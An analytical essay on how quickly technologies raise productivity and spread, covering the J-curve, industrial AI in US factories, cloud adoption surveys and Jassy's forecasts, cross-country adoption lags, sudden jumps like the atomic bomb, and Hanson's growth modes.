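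In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, after adjusting for know-how related to computer hardware and software. Most of the difference seems to come from software. Syverson's slides give an adjustment of 12.4% for software alone in 2016, and he judged that the J-curve for hardware had already ended.

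This adjustment is large, but it leaves a substantial part of the slowdown after 2004 to other causes. Output per hour grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than it had during the boom. Even if the entire 15.9% gap had opened between 2005 and 2017, it would have lowered measured growth by only about 1.1 points a year. Some of the gap must have opened earlier, because firms were already investing heavily in computers. The comparison is rough, since output per hour and total factor productivity are different measures.

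### Industrial AI in American factories

In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI might be causing another J-curve, which could explain part of the weak growth of the previous decade. But few firms used AI then. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of American factories used any as late as 2021, so AI can hardly have slowed the whole economy much. Factory records can still show whether productivity dips at the factories that adopt it.

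McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for one in two US Census Bureau datasets. One is a 2021 survey sent to managers at roughly a tenth of the country's 300,000 factories, with a 68% response rate. The other tracks about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. The data on AI use predate ChatGPT and cover technologies such as machine vision for checking products, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and industrial robots that learn.

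In the 2021 survey, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use, after adjusting for size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. When McElheran and colleagues compared firms with their own earlier performance, the loss was about 2%. Better-run factories are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would mean that both estimates understate the loss.

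McElheran and colleagues therefore also tried to isolate factories that used more AI for reasons unrelated to expected gains. Factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used less AI than the others. Comparing the two groups gives a productivity loss of 44%, or about $11 million a year, which is as much as the average factory's profit. This estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of the sample that would use much AI only if they had the expertise. Even for them it is hard to believe, and it relies on the assumption that AI expertise affects productivity only by leading to more AI use. The researchers found some support for this assumption in factories that make small custom orders, where expertise did not lead to more AI use and had no significant link with productivity. The smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical adopter, though errors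 in measuring AI use may make them too low.

Other changes in the factories suggest real disruption. Factories that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between stages of production, bought more robots and employed fewer workers. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip is mostly a real loss during a difficult change and only partly a failure to count investment, unlike in the example above, where the only problem was in the accounts.

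Firms that already used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 then had faster growth in employment, sales and output per worker. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. But this comparison leaves out firms that closed, and faster growth does not prove that the surviving firms had recovered their earlier losses. The data also omit the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted.

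Young firms recovered best. For each standard deviation of additional AI use, output per worker grew about 2% more at younger factories between 2017 and 2021. Firms trying to enter new markets or launch new products also lost less in the short run. Factories that make a few products in a continuous flow did too, since this gives an AI system more consistent data to learn from.

Factories at least 25 years old suffered most of the losses. Many of them dropped routines when they adopted AI, such as having front-line workers review performance figures and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that losing such routines explains about half of the fall in productivity at older factories. The pattern resembles electrification, where new cotton mills had less to give up than old ones. Part of the loss may be avoidable if managers can keep the routines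 that still work.

### Gordon's objection and the problem of dates

A J-curve can explain almost any disappointing result. It predicts that productivity will eventually rise after a new technology spreads, but if no rise appears, a forecaster can say that firms are still investing. Past delays vary too much to set a limit on the wait. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to raise productivity growth in the United States, while electric motors and combustion engines took about 25, so a forecaster can choose whichever delay fits the data. In "Waiting for Godot", a 1997 paper on computers, the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained that the long run was too vague a period to plan for.

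Defenders of the J-curve can reply that it predicts more than a late rise in productivity. It also predicts that, while measured productivity is low, firms will spend heavily on training and reorganisation and investors will value them at more than their visible assets. Researchers can check this before productivity rises, and a technology that nobody was investing in would fail the test. But firms also spend heavily on projects that turn out to be useless, and investors sometimes overvalue those firms. Only the later gains distinguish a good investment from a bad one, so anyone who cites the J-curve to explain weak productivity should say in advance by what date they expect it to rise.

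Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks there may be few productivity gains still to come. In his view, computers and the internet were less important than electricity and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century, and most of the gains from them came in the boom that ended in 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention his doubts about the promise of current technology as an alternative to their own explanation for slow growth.

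Defenders of the analogy have mostly answered a different criticism, that computers and electricity spread at speeds too different to compare. Electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to grow from about 0.5% to 38%. By David's estimate, computers' share of equipment services grew by the same amount in 18 years. If both were heading for 100%, the S-curve growth rate is about 0.19 a year for electricity and 0.27 for computers, so computers spread less than 50% faster. David thought even this exaggerated the difference, because his figures adjust for quality improvements in computers but not in motors.

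Another economist, Jack Triplett, objected that computers had become cheaper far more quickly than electricity ever did. David answered with an estimate by Sichel that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. Electricity became only 1.3% cheaper a year between 1892 and 1902, but the rate rose to 6.8% over the next decade and then to 10% between 1912 and 1920. Triplett thought Sichel's figure was much too low. David replied that larger programs had used up much of the extra speed of new machines, so users gained less than the hardware figures implied.

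These replies show that the comparison is reasonable, but they do not answer Gordon's claim about size. The strongest evidence against him is the 15.9% in uncounted productivity, which is in addition to whatever computers contributed to the official figures. Over the thirty years after Solow's remark, that is about half a percentage point a year. According to the national estimates, electricity raised productivity in manufacturing by between 15% and 33% in the 1920s alone. Manufacturing was only part of the economy, so the two effects are closer than these numbers suggest, but Gordon's ranking of electricity above computers is still easier to defend than the reverse.

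## Cloud computing since 2006

At the end of the computer boom, a firm that wanted more computing power usually bought servers, kept them in its own building and employed people to run them. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet through Amazon Web Services (AWS). DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, describe the main change as financial. Firms used to have to buy equipment up front, and now they can pay for computing as they use it.

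Cloud computing avoided some of the obstacles that had slowed electrification. A customer can rent a server within minutes, pay little upfront, and stop paying if the experiment fails. Even so, large companies report having moved less than a third of their applications to public clouds, meaning computers that a provider such as AWS rents to many customers. Cloud computing therefore gives some idea of how long a technology takes to spread when it is easy to buy but hard to fit into an existing firm.

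### Why moving took longer than buying

Large companies have usually built up their software over decades. The program that takes orders may depend on a stock database, which feeds the accounts, and some of these may run only on one old type of machine. The quickest way to move a program is to copy it unchanged to a rented server, but if it ran all day on the company's own machine, the company will now pay rent all day. To save money, programmers often have to rewrite the program while keeping the business running. If the company has already paid for its servers, closing them saves only the running costs, and old factories kept their steam engines for the same reason.

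In March and April 2026 the research firm Foundry surveyed 527 people who help to buy cloud services for their organisations. In its *Cloud Computing Study*, 56% found it challenging to integrate the cloud with their existing systems, 50% to modernise old software and 49% to move data. On security, 63% had trouble protecting data in the cloud, 54% finding people with cloud security skills and 41% complying with regulations. In total, 94% had met some obstacle in the previous year, compared with 96% in 2022. All of these organisations already used the cloud or planned to, so the results don't show why others stayed out.

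Moving only some of a company's software to the cloud may not recover the cost. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such migrations, estimates that they generally break even when about half of a company's computing is in the cloud. A likely reason is that the company pays for both the cloud and its own data centre until it can close the data centre. Similarly, the mills that added electric motors but kept their old power source gained little.

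The PGA Tour, which runs professional golf tournaments in the United States, used to load its servers onto trucks each week and rebuild its system at the next course. According to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s Andy Jassy sees a $1 trillion cloud*, it moved to AWS when it opened a new headquarters about five years ago and chose not to install computers there. Like many factory owners, it switched when it needed a new building anyway. (AWS sponsors the tour, so this is also an advertisement.)

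### New firms and old firms

A company founded after 2006 could avoid all of this by renting from the start. AWS's early customers were developers and start-ups, CIO Dive notes, and its flexibility attracted internet companies such as Netflix. Microsoft, which already sold software to most large companies, could move those customers to the cloud later.

The best evidence on whether young firms gained more comes from Britain, where DeStefano and colleagues studied 8,251 firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt the cloud, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers instead used differences in access to fibre broadband, which made it practical to send large amounts of data off-site. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers fitted about 30% of Britain's telephone exchanges with fibre. Only firms within about a kilometre of an exchange saw a large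 improvement, and the locations of many exchanges had been chosen for reasons that long predated the internet. Fibre at the local exchange made a firm about 10 percentage points more likely to use the cloud, and each kilometre of distance reduced this effect by about 3 points.

DeStefano and colleagues estimate that over the seven years, the cloud raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year at firms that were at most ten years old in 2008. Older firms had no significant increase in either, but they closed more of their sites and opened fewer new ones. They also cut their investment in computer equipment per employee by 48%, while young firms showed no significant change, perhaps because they had less equipment to replace. The gains also came quickly, with employment at nearby firms rising within two years of fibre's arrival.

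These estimates are probably too large to apply to young firms in general. The average young firm in the sample had fewer than 20 employees, so a few new jobs were a large percentage increase. The method also measures the effect only on firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and they may have had more to gain than others. In a simpler comparison, which follows the same firms over time but ignores broadband, young adopters had about 42% more employment over the whole period, or 5% a year. DeStefano and colleagues also report higher sales per worker in both groups. For young firms, the reported gain in sales per worker is almost as large as the gain in sales, which is hard to reconcile with employment having grown nearly as fast as sales.

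Surprisingly, the older firms were more likely to use the cloud. About 35% of them used some cloud service, compared with 25% of young firms, if 2008 is left out. The published averages are lower because they include that year, when the researchers counted nobody as a user. But the sample excludes every firm founded after 2008, which means it leaves out most of the firms that could have started in the cloud. A firm with old systems can also still buy cloud e-mail, even if those systems make it harder to move everything else.

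### Four measures of the same technology

Estimates of how far the cloud has spread depend on what people count.

| What is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU enterprises that pay for any cloud service | 2025 | 52.7% |
| EU enterprises that rent computing power to run their own software | 2025 | about 15% |
| Large companies' applications in public clouds | May 2026 | 27% |
| Global IT spending that is not on companies' own premises, according to Jassy | July 2026 | about 15% |

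The first figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the share was only 17.8% in 2014 and that Finland's reached 79.2% in 2025. The share counts all enterprises that pay for cloud services, and much of their use is light. EUbusiness reports that 85.2% of these enterprises used the services for e-mail, but only 28.2% rented computing power for their own software. Multiplying 28.2% by the 52.7% of all enterprises that paid for cloud services gives the 15% in the second row.

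The third figure comes closer to measuring depth. Goldman Sachs regularly surveys roughly 100 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computing, about what share of their applications they have moved to public clouds. The technology analyst Benedict Evans charted the results in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2025), a widely used set of slides. He described the cloud as "old and boring - but still only 30% of workflows" and used this to argue that companies will also take a long time to deploy AI.

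A broader definition would give a higher number. AIwire's *Steady Shift in Enterprise Workloads to Cloud* (2016) reported an estimate by the technology analyst firm 451 Research that 41% of companies' workloads (the jobs their computers do) ran in clouds that year. Goldman's figure was 11% in June and 18% in December. Most of the difference probably comes from private clouds, which use similar software on computers reserved for one company and often owned by it. The number also depends on how one counts finished programs that firms use over the internet. When 451 Research asked organisations in 2023 about their main computing environments, 28% named such programs and only 16% named public cloud infrastructure. Evans's 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much software large companies have moved, but it understates how much they do online.

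### What the S-curve shows

Goldman Sachs's June survey report (Borges, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives results from 23 surveys since December 2014. In each survey, executives also forecast their share three years ahead. The table compares some of these forecasts with the results of the survey nearest to the target date.

| Survey | Share in public clouds | Forecast for three years later | Actual share about three years later |
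|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| December 2015 | 6% | 16% | 26% |
| December 2016 | 18% | 38% | 23% |
| December 2018 | 26% | 38% | 22% |
| December 2019 | 23% | 43% | 31% |
| March 2023 | 31% | 51% | 27% |

Press reports from the time broadly match the series. Fudzilla (2020) gives the same share and forecast for December 2019. *CIOs expect one-third of workloads to run in cloud by 2019*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the same 18% for the survey around the end of 2016 but a forecast of 34% rather than 38%.

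The executives underestimated the first rise, and since late 2016 they have overestimated every three-year change shown here. They presumably knew more than an outside forecaster because they were planning their own companies' projects, but they were still wrong by 12 to 24 percentage points. Other surveys had similar results. According to Fierce Network's *CIOs say nearly half of enterprise application workloads*, Morgan Stanley's survey put the share at 27% at the end of 2022, and the executives surveyed expected it to reach almost half by the end of 2025.

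If we assume that every application will eventually move to the cloud, fitting a logistic curve to all 23 surveys gives an S-curve rate, k, of about 0.15. The share would then take about 29 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and would reach 50% in early 2030. The fitted curve gives 9% for December 2014, when the real share was 4%, and 36% for May 2026, when it was 27%. Eurostat's figures for the share of enterprises and the figures for electric motors in American factories give the same k. This is probably a coincidence, not evidence that firms absorb new technology at a fixed speed.

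The series looks more like a fast rise followed by a very slow one. The share rose from 4% to 18% in two years, with k at about 0.83. Since December 2016, k has been about 0.07, and at that rate growth from 10% to 90% would take 66 years. Part of the early rise may be due to a change in the question or in who answered it, because between June and December 2016 the share rose from 11% to 18% and the three-year forecast doubled from 19% to 38%. Small movements are also unreliable in a sample of 100 companies, so the fall from 31% to 27% since 2023 may only mean that the share has stopped growing.

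The assumed ceiling matters as much as the dates. If only 35% of applications will ever move to the cloud, the share that had moved rose from 11% to 51% of the eventual total in the two years to December 2016. That gives a k of about 1.05, which means going from 10% to 90% in just over four years, though the later surveys do not follow that curve either. A ceiling well below 100% is plausible because some software is moving back. Foundry's respondents had returned an average of 22% of their workloads to their own premises, mostly citing security, cost or performance. A logistic curve can only rise, so it cannot represent firms that try the cloud and then move back.

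### Jassy's forecast

On a call with investors on 30 July 2026, Jassy said that 85% of global IT spending was still on companies' own premises and that "that equation is going to flip in the next 10 to 20 years". Fortune (2026) reported that he also said AWS was "winning the lion's share" of large companies' plans to move. He repeated the figure and the forecast in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*. Amazon sells cloud computing and was asking investors to accept about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, so it needed them to believe that a large market remained untapped.

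Jassy's figure could still be right, but spending is not directly comparable with applications. Foundry's respondents expected to spend 26% of their IT budgets on the cloud in the following year, nearly twice the 15% that Jassy's figure implies. They were all existing or prospective cloud customers, so a lower share for the whole world is plausible. However, the same surveys put respondents' share at 32% in 2022, which is harder to reconcile with his figure.

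Jassy's forecast can also mean two things. If "flip" means that 85% of spending will be in the cloud, k would have to be about 0.35 to get there in ten years, or 0.17 in twenty. If it only means that the cloud will pass 50%, k would have to be 0.17 or 0.09. Even 0.09 is slightly faster than the rate at which large companies have moved their applications since the end of 2016, so his timetable requires adoption to accelerate. AI might cause that, but a technology that anyone could buy in 2006 would still need thirty or forty years to take over most spending.

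### The revenue comparison

Jassy has also used the cloud's history to show how fast AI is growing. In Amazon's April 2026 shareholder letter, he wrote that AWS had a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. Three years into what he calls the AI wave, AWS's AI business had a run rate of over $15 billion, nearly 260 times as much. Gerut reports that it exceeded $25 billion by the summer.

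The growth is real, but the two businesses started from very different positions, which the comparison leaves out. In 2006 AWS had no customers and had to persuade companies to trust their computing to a company known for selling books. When the AI boom began, AWS already had data centres, sales staff and contracts with many of the firms that would want AI. Jassy writes that customers want to run AI near their existing data and applications, and that more of these are on AWS than anywhere else. AWS's total run rate was $142 billion at the end of 2025, so AI accounted for only about a tenth of an established business. Jassy's starting dates are also inconsistent, as in his comparison with electricity, because he counts AWS from its launch but AI only from around the release of ChatGPT.

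The $15 billion also isn't broken down by customer. AI laboratories rent enormous amounts of computing to train and run their models, and the letter mentions a commitment of over $100 billion from OpenAI alone. *Amazon earnings beat Wall Street's expectations as its cloud finds altitude* (Carroll, 2025) reports that Amazon was building a cluster of roughly half a million AI chips for Anthropic, another laboratory. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and recorded pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on that investment in the third quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2026). A laboratory's spending on training shows that investors expect AI to be useful, not that an insurer or a hospital has changed how it works. Some of the laboratories' spending does serve paying customers, but this is not separated from training in the $15 billion.

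AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 39% higher than a year earlier, yet in Goldman's surveys the share of applications in public clouds has not risen since March 2023. This may be partly because laboratories and internet companies can buy much more computing, and existing customers can use more, without any older companies moving their accounting to the cloud. Cloud revenue is therefore a poor measure of how quickly ordinary firms are changing.

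### How good a precedent is the cloud for AI?

The cloud mainly changed how companies get computing. If a firm moves its payroll program to a rented server, the program calculates the same wages as before. The benefits, such as lower costs or the ability to expand quickly, are often modest for a large firm whose needs are steady. AI changes what computers can do, and a company might gain far more from using it than from moving its payroll. The slow move to the cloud is therefore weak evidence that firms would be as slow to adopt AI. Evans himself points out that people knew the physical limits of what personal computers, the web and smartphones could offer in the next year, but nobody knows how much better AI will become.

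AI can also spread over the cloud that already exists. A company can send text to a model in someone else's data centre without first moving its own software there, much as a factory could buy power once a utility had built the line. But supply still matters, and in this respect AI is more like electricity than like the early cloud. Jassy wrote in April that AWS lacked the capacity to meet all the demand, even after adding 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025.

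To do more than answer general questions, an AI system needs a company's data and permission to act in its systems, so it faces many of the obstacles that slowed cloud adoption. In Foundry's survey, 50% of respondents named security, privacy and compliance as a concern about running AI in a public cloud, 39% named integration with existing systems and 35% named a lack of AI expertise. Lack of expertise may become less of a problem as the tools get easier to use, but better models alone seem less likely to resolve compliance concerns.

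But AI might also make the old systems easier to replace. Borges and colleagues report that Snowflake, which stores and analyses data in the cloud, has grown faster because AI programming tools have made it easier to move from older products. McKinsey expects generative AI to cut the time and cost of reworking applications. Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told investors in July that customers who want the full benefits of AI are moving to the cloud faster. In Foundry's survey, 74% of respondents said their organisation had accelerated its move in the past year, up from 63% in 2024.

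Goldman's figures do not show this acceleration, at least up to May 2026. Both surveys could be right if companies are moving some software out of public clouds as quickly as they move other software in. Borges and colleagues suggest another explanation, that generative AI has itself made companies pause while they decide where to run it. If AI is removing the main cost of migration, the share of applications in public clouds should soon start to rise again, perhaps towards the 47% that executives now expect by 2029. They have expected between 45% and 51% in every survey since March 2023.

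## Other technologies: average delays and sudden jumps

Electricity and cloud computing may not be typical. People can support a forecast of either slow or sudden change from AI by choosing their examples, such as technologies that took decades to spread or the atomic bomb. Economists have collected data on how long a wider range of technologies took to spread between countries. The evidence on sudden jumps is less systematic, because researchers looked specifically for jumps.

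### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, a delay Comin and Hobijn call the adoption lag.

They did not look up when each country first used a technology. They inferred the date from the way its use grew afterwards, with a formula that in simplified form is

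y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use (such as the tonnage of steamships), t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The full version also allows for income. The slope of the curve is b + c/(t − τ − D), where t − τ − D is the number of years since adoption. The second term adds c/5 to the growth rate five years after adoption, but only c/50 after fifty years. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

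The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the paper with an average lag of 47 years, discarded nearly a third of its estimates because they put adoption more than ten years before the invention. This rule removes dates that are much too early but keeps many that are too late, so it probably makes the average too high. The median lag was only 35 years.

The average lag of 45 years measures how long technologies took to reach different countries. Electricity's forty years in American factories came after it had arrived, so the average doesn't show that they were normal. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. For electricity it was 47 years, which puts adoption in the average country in 1929. By then electric motors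 already provided 78% of the drive in American factories. In a country where anyone can already open an AI chatbot, most of the adoption lag is over.

Electricity's adoption lag was typical of its time. Comin and Mestieri estimate average lags of 49 years for the telephone, 36 for the car and 57 for the tractor, all invented between 1876 and 1892. Lags have become much shorter since then. Comin and Hobijn find that countries adopted a technology about 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented, and that this trend began long before computers.

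The trend cannot continue in a straight line, as they point out. The internet, which they and later researchers date from 1983, had an average lag of about six years, so on a straight line a technology from the late 1990s would already have had a lag of zero. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo instead fitted a percentage decline to 31 technologies and found that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Their formula gives a lag of about nine years for a technology invented in 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet.

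Individual technologies stray far from the trend, so that figure is not a reliable forecast. Fourth-generation mobile networks took an average of two years to arrive. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954, about three times as long as the formula gives. Electric cars took 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, policy support and how easily a technology can expand may explain these differences. So a recent invention can still spread slowly if it needs expensive equipment.

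### Arrival and depth of use

The same formula also measures depth. If two countries adopted a technology in the same year, the one that uses much less of it has a lower value of a, which shifts its whole curve down. Comin and Mestieri compared these values with the average for 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan. The table converts some of their results into percentages.

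| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Depth of use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Newer technologies arrived much sooner, and the difference in arrival times between rich and poor countries shrank. But poor countries use newer technologies less intensively, relative to rich ones, than they use technologies from two hundred years ago, even after Comin and Mestieri allow for their lower incomes. In these examples, the gap in depth of use widened mostly between rail freight and electricity, with no clear trend since.

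The depth of a technology's use affects economic output. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put only their estimates of adoption lags and depth of use into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

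Fink and colleagues report that the gap in depth is now closing, but their evidence is weak. It comes from three generations of mobile networks, for which they counted everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone. For the internet, they estimate that depth in developing countries is still only about 44% of the level in advanced economies.

Cloud computing has a similar history, although neither dataset includes it. More than half of EU enterprises pay for a cloud service, but large companies have moved only 27% of their applications to the cloud. Rapid arrival is therefore normal for a digital technology, so AI's rapid arrival does not show that deep use will soon follow. However, these studies do not show how long deep use takes within one rich country, because they measure depth as a fixed gap between countries.

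In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow an S-shaped logistic curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. For example, firms can keep adding computers after the share of firms with a computer has reached 100%.

### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a technology that changed the world within a few years. It needed only one buyer, while most of the other technologies here needed many separate ones.

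Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of each. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), this number rises from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years, and then reaches about 4,500 in 1945. At the old pace, the just over eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project Grace was summarising, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress.

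Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, three years after the project began and less than seven years after the discovery.

Grace lists several features that may explain the jump. Fission released a new form of energy, far more concentrated than chemical energy. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, which is why Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear pile as an example of a sudden threshold.

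The threshold is only part of the explanation. In the online discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that engineers also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another objects that people can make any event look gradual by choosing a convenient measure and period. Both have a point. Explosive power did jump, but making the material took years and most of the project's money, and people inside the project could follow that work. The public learned of the bomb when it fell on Hiroshima, so whether people had warning depended on secrecy as well as on how suddenly the technology improved.

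The atomic bomb avoided almost all the delays that slowed electric motors. One government paid for it, and modified versions of existing aircraft carried it. Using it didn't require any industry to reorganise or any customers to learn a new way of working. Historians disagree about how far the bombs, rather than the Soviet declaration of war, caused Japan's surrender. But only the United States had nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the first Soviet test four years later, and even a handful of bombs was enough that other governments had to take them into account immediately.

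Nuclear technology spread slowly through the economy. Nuclear power stations began supplying electricity in the 1950s and still generate only about a tenth of the world's supply. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar from the atomic bomb, though it calls the evidence weak. Armed forces will sometimes pay almost any price for a small, powerful weapon, but a factory owner needs a new method to be cheaper or better than the old one.

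### How common are sudden jumps?

AI Impacts looked for other cases and measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For example, suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record was a definite break from it.

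The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The events include the atomic bomb, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and an Egyptian pyramid. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

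The 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had made a big jump. It adds that if only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%. Neither survey used a random sample, so the true rate is unknown, but large jumps are clearly neither the norm nor extremely rare.

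A technology can also break a record by a wide margin without being very useful. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of around 400 years of progress at the previous rate. Its owners never filled its holds, and ran it at a loss for years before selling it to lay telegraph cable. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was also of limited use, since it worked for only about a month in 1858 and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

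Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Progress was smoother on measures closer to what people wanted. Penicillin, for example, did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have sharply raised the amount of cotton that one person could clean in a day, but American cotton production was already growing very fast and stayed on the same trend. This evidence is only suggestive, because few of the trends covered whole industries or societies.

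Some of the jumps came from steady progress on something else, so a sudden jump in one measure can be predictable from another. Aircraft became faster year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Similarly, the first intercontinental missile cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

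Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier progress, although that comparison used just two years of competition results. Two trends are too few to show that AI always improves smoothly.

The survey also found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a new material broke the trend in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old trend.

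### Hanson's growth modes

Jumps in single technologies say little about the speed of the whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson looked at that directly. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of roughly steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In each era output doubled at its own pace. In the simplest version of the model, total output is a sum

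Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/d₁) + A₂·2^(t/d₂) + A₃·2^(t/d₃) + …

where each d is the doubling time of one way of life, or mode. A new mode starts out tiny, so at first it barely affects the total. Because it grows much faster, it eventually dominates. The earlier example of human output plus AI output that triples every year has the same structure. Hanson also fitted a version in which modes can support one another, and there farming replaced hunting, but industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother change.

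| Mode | Output doubles in | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (Hanson's "hunting") | about 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry, as observed in the twentieth century | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Industry, once fully established in Hanson's model | about 6 years | about 150 times |

If another growth mode brought a speed-up of 150 to 250 times, a doubling time of six years would shrink to between 9 and 15 days. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times would shorten the observed doubling time of fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson described the predicted change as a shift, within five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

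The model also gives a rough date for the next mode. Each earlier mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred, or eight to nine doublings, before the next one took over. Output has doubled about seven times since 1765, counting the doublings in *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay on the history of world output, and the one that ended in 2019. On this count industry has one or two doublings left, which would take roughly twenty to forty years at the recent pace. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date, and Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The model does not identify a cause. One candidate is the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, but Hanson expects current AI to take decades.

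The model is based on only two transitions, foraging to farming and farming to industry. These are too few to show how much a third might vary, or whether there will be one. The figures for the early eras are also more estimates than measurements. Hanson (1998), an early version of the paper, explains that the economist Brad De Long built the series by joining output data to older population estimates, and that Hanson then changed the prehistoric estimates. Hanson has called the data on early eras "pretty poor". In the debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own growth model doubted that advanced mathematics added much to verbal argument when the data were so bad.

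The same record could also be one long acceleration, with no separate modes. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doublings that ended between the years 1000 and 1975 took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Growth since then fits neither account well. The latest doubling took 19 years, whereas a continuing acceleration should have brought the doubling time below 15 years, and Hanson wrote in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that it was slowly approaching six.

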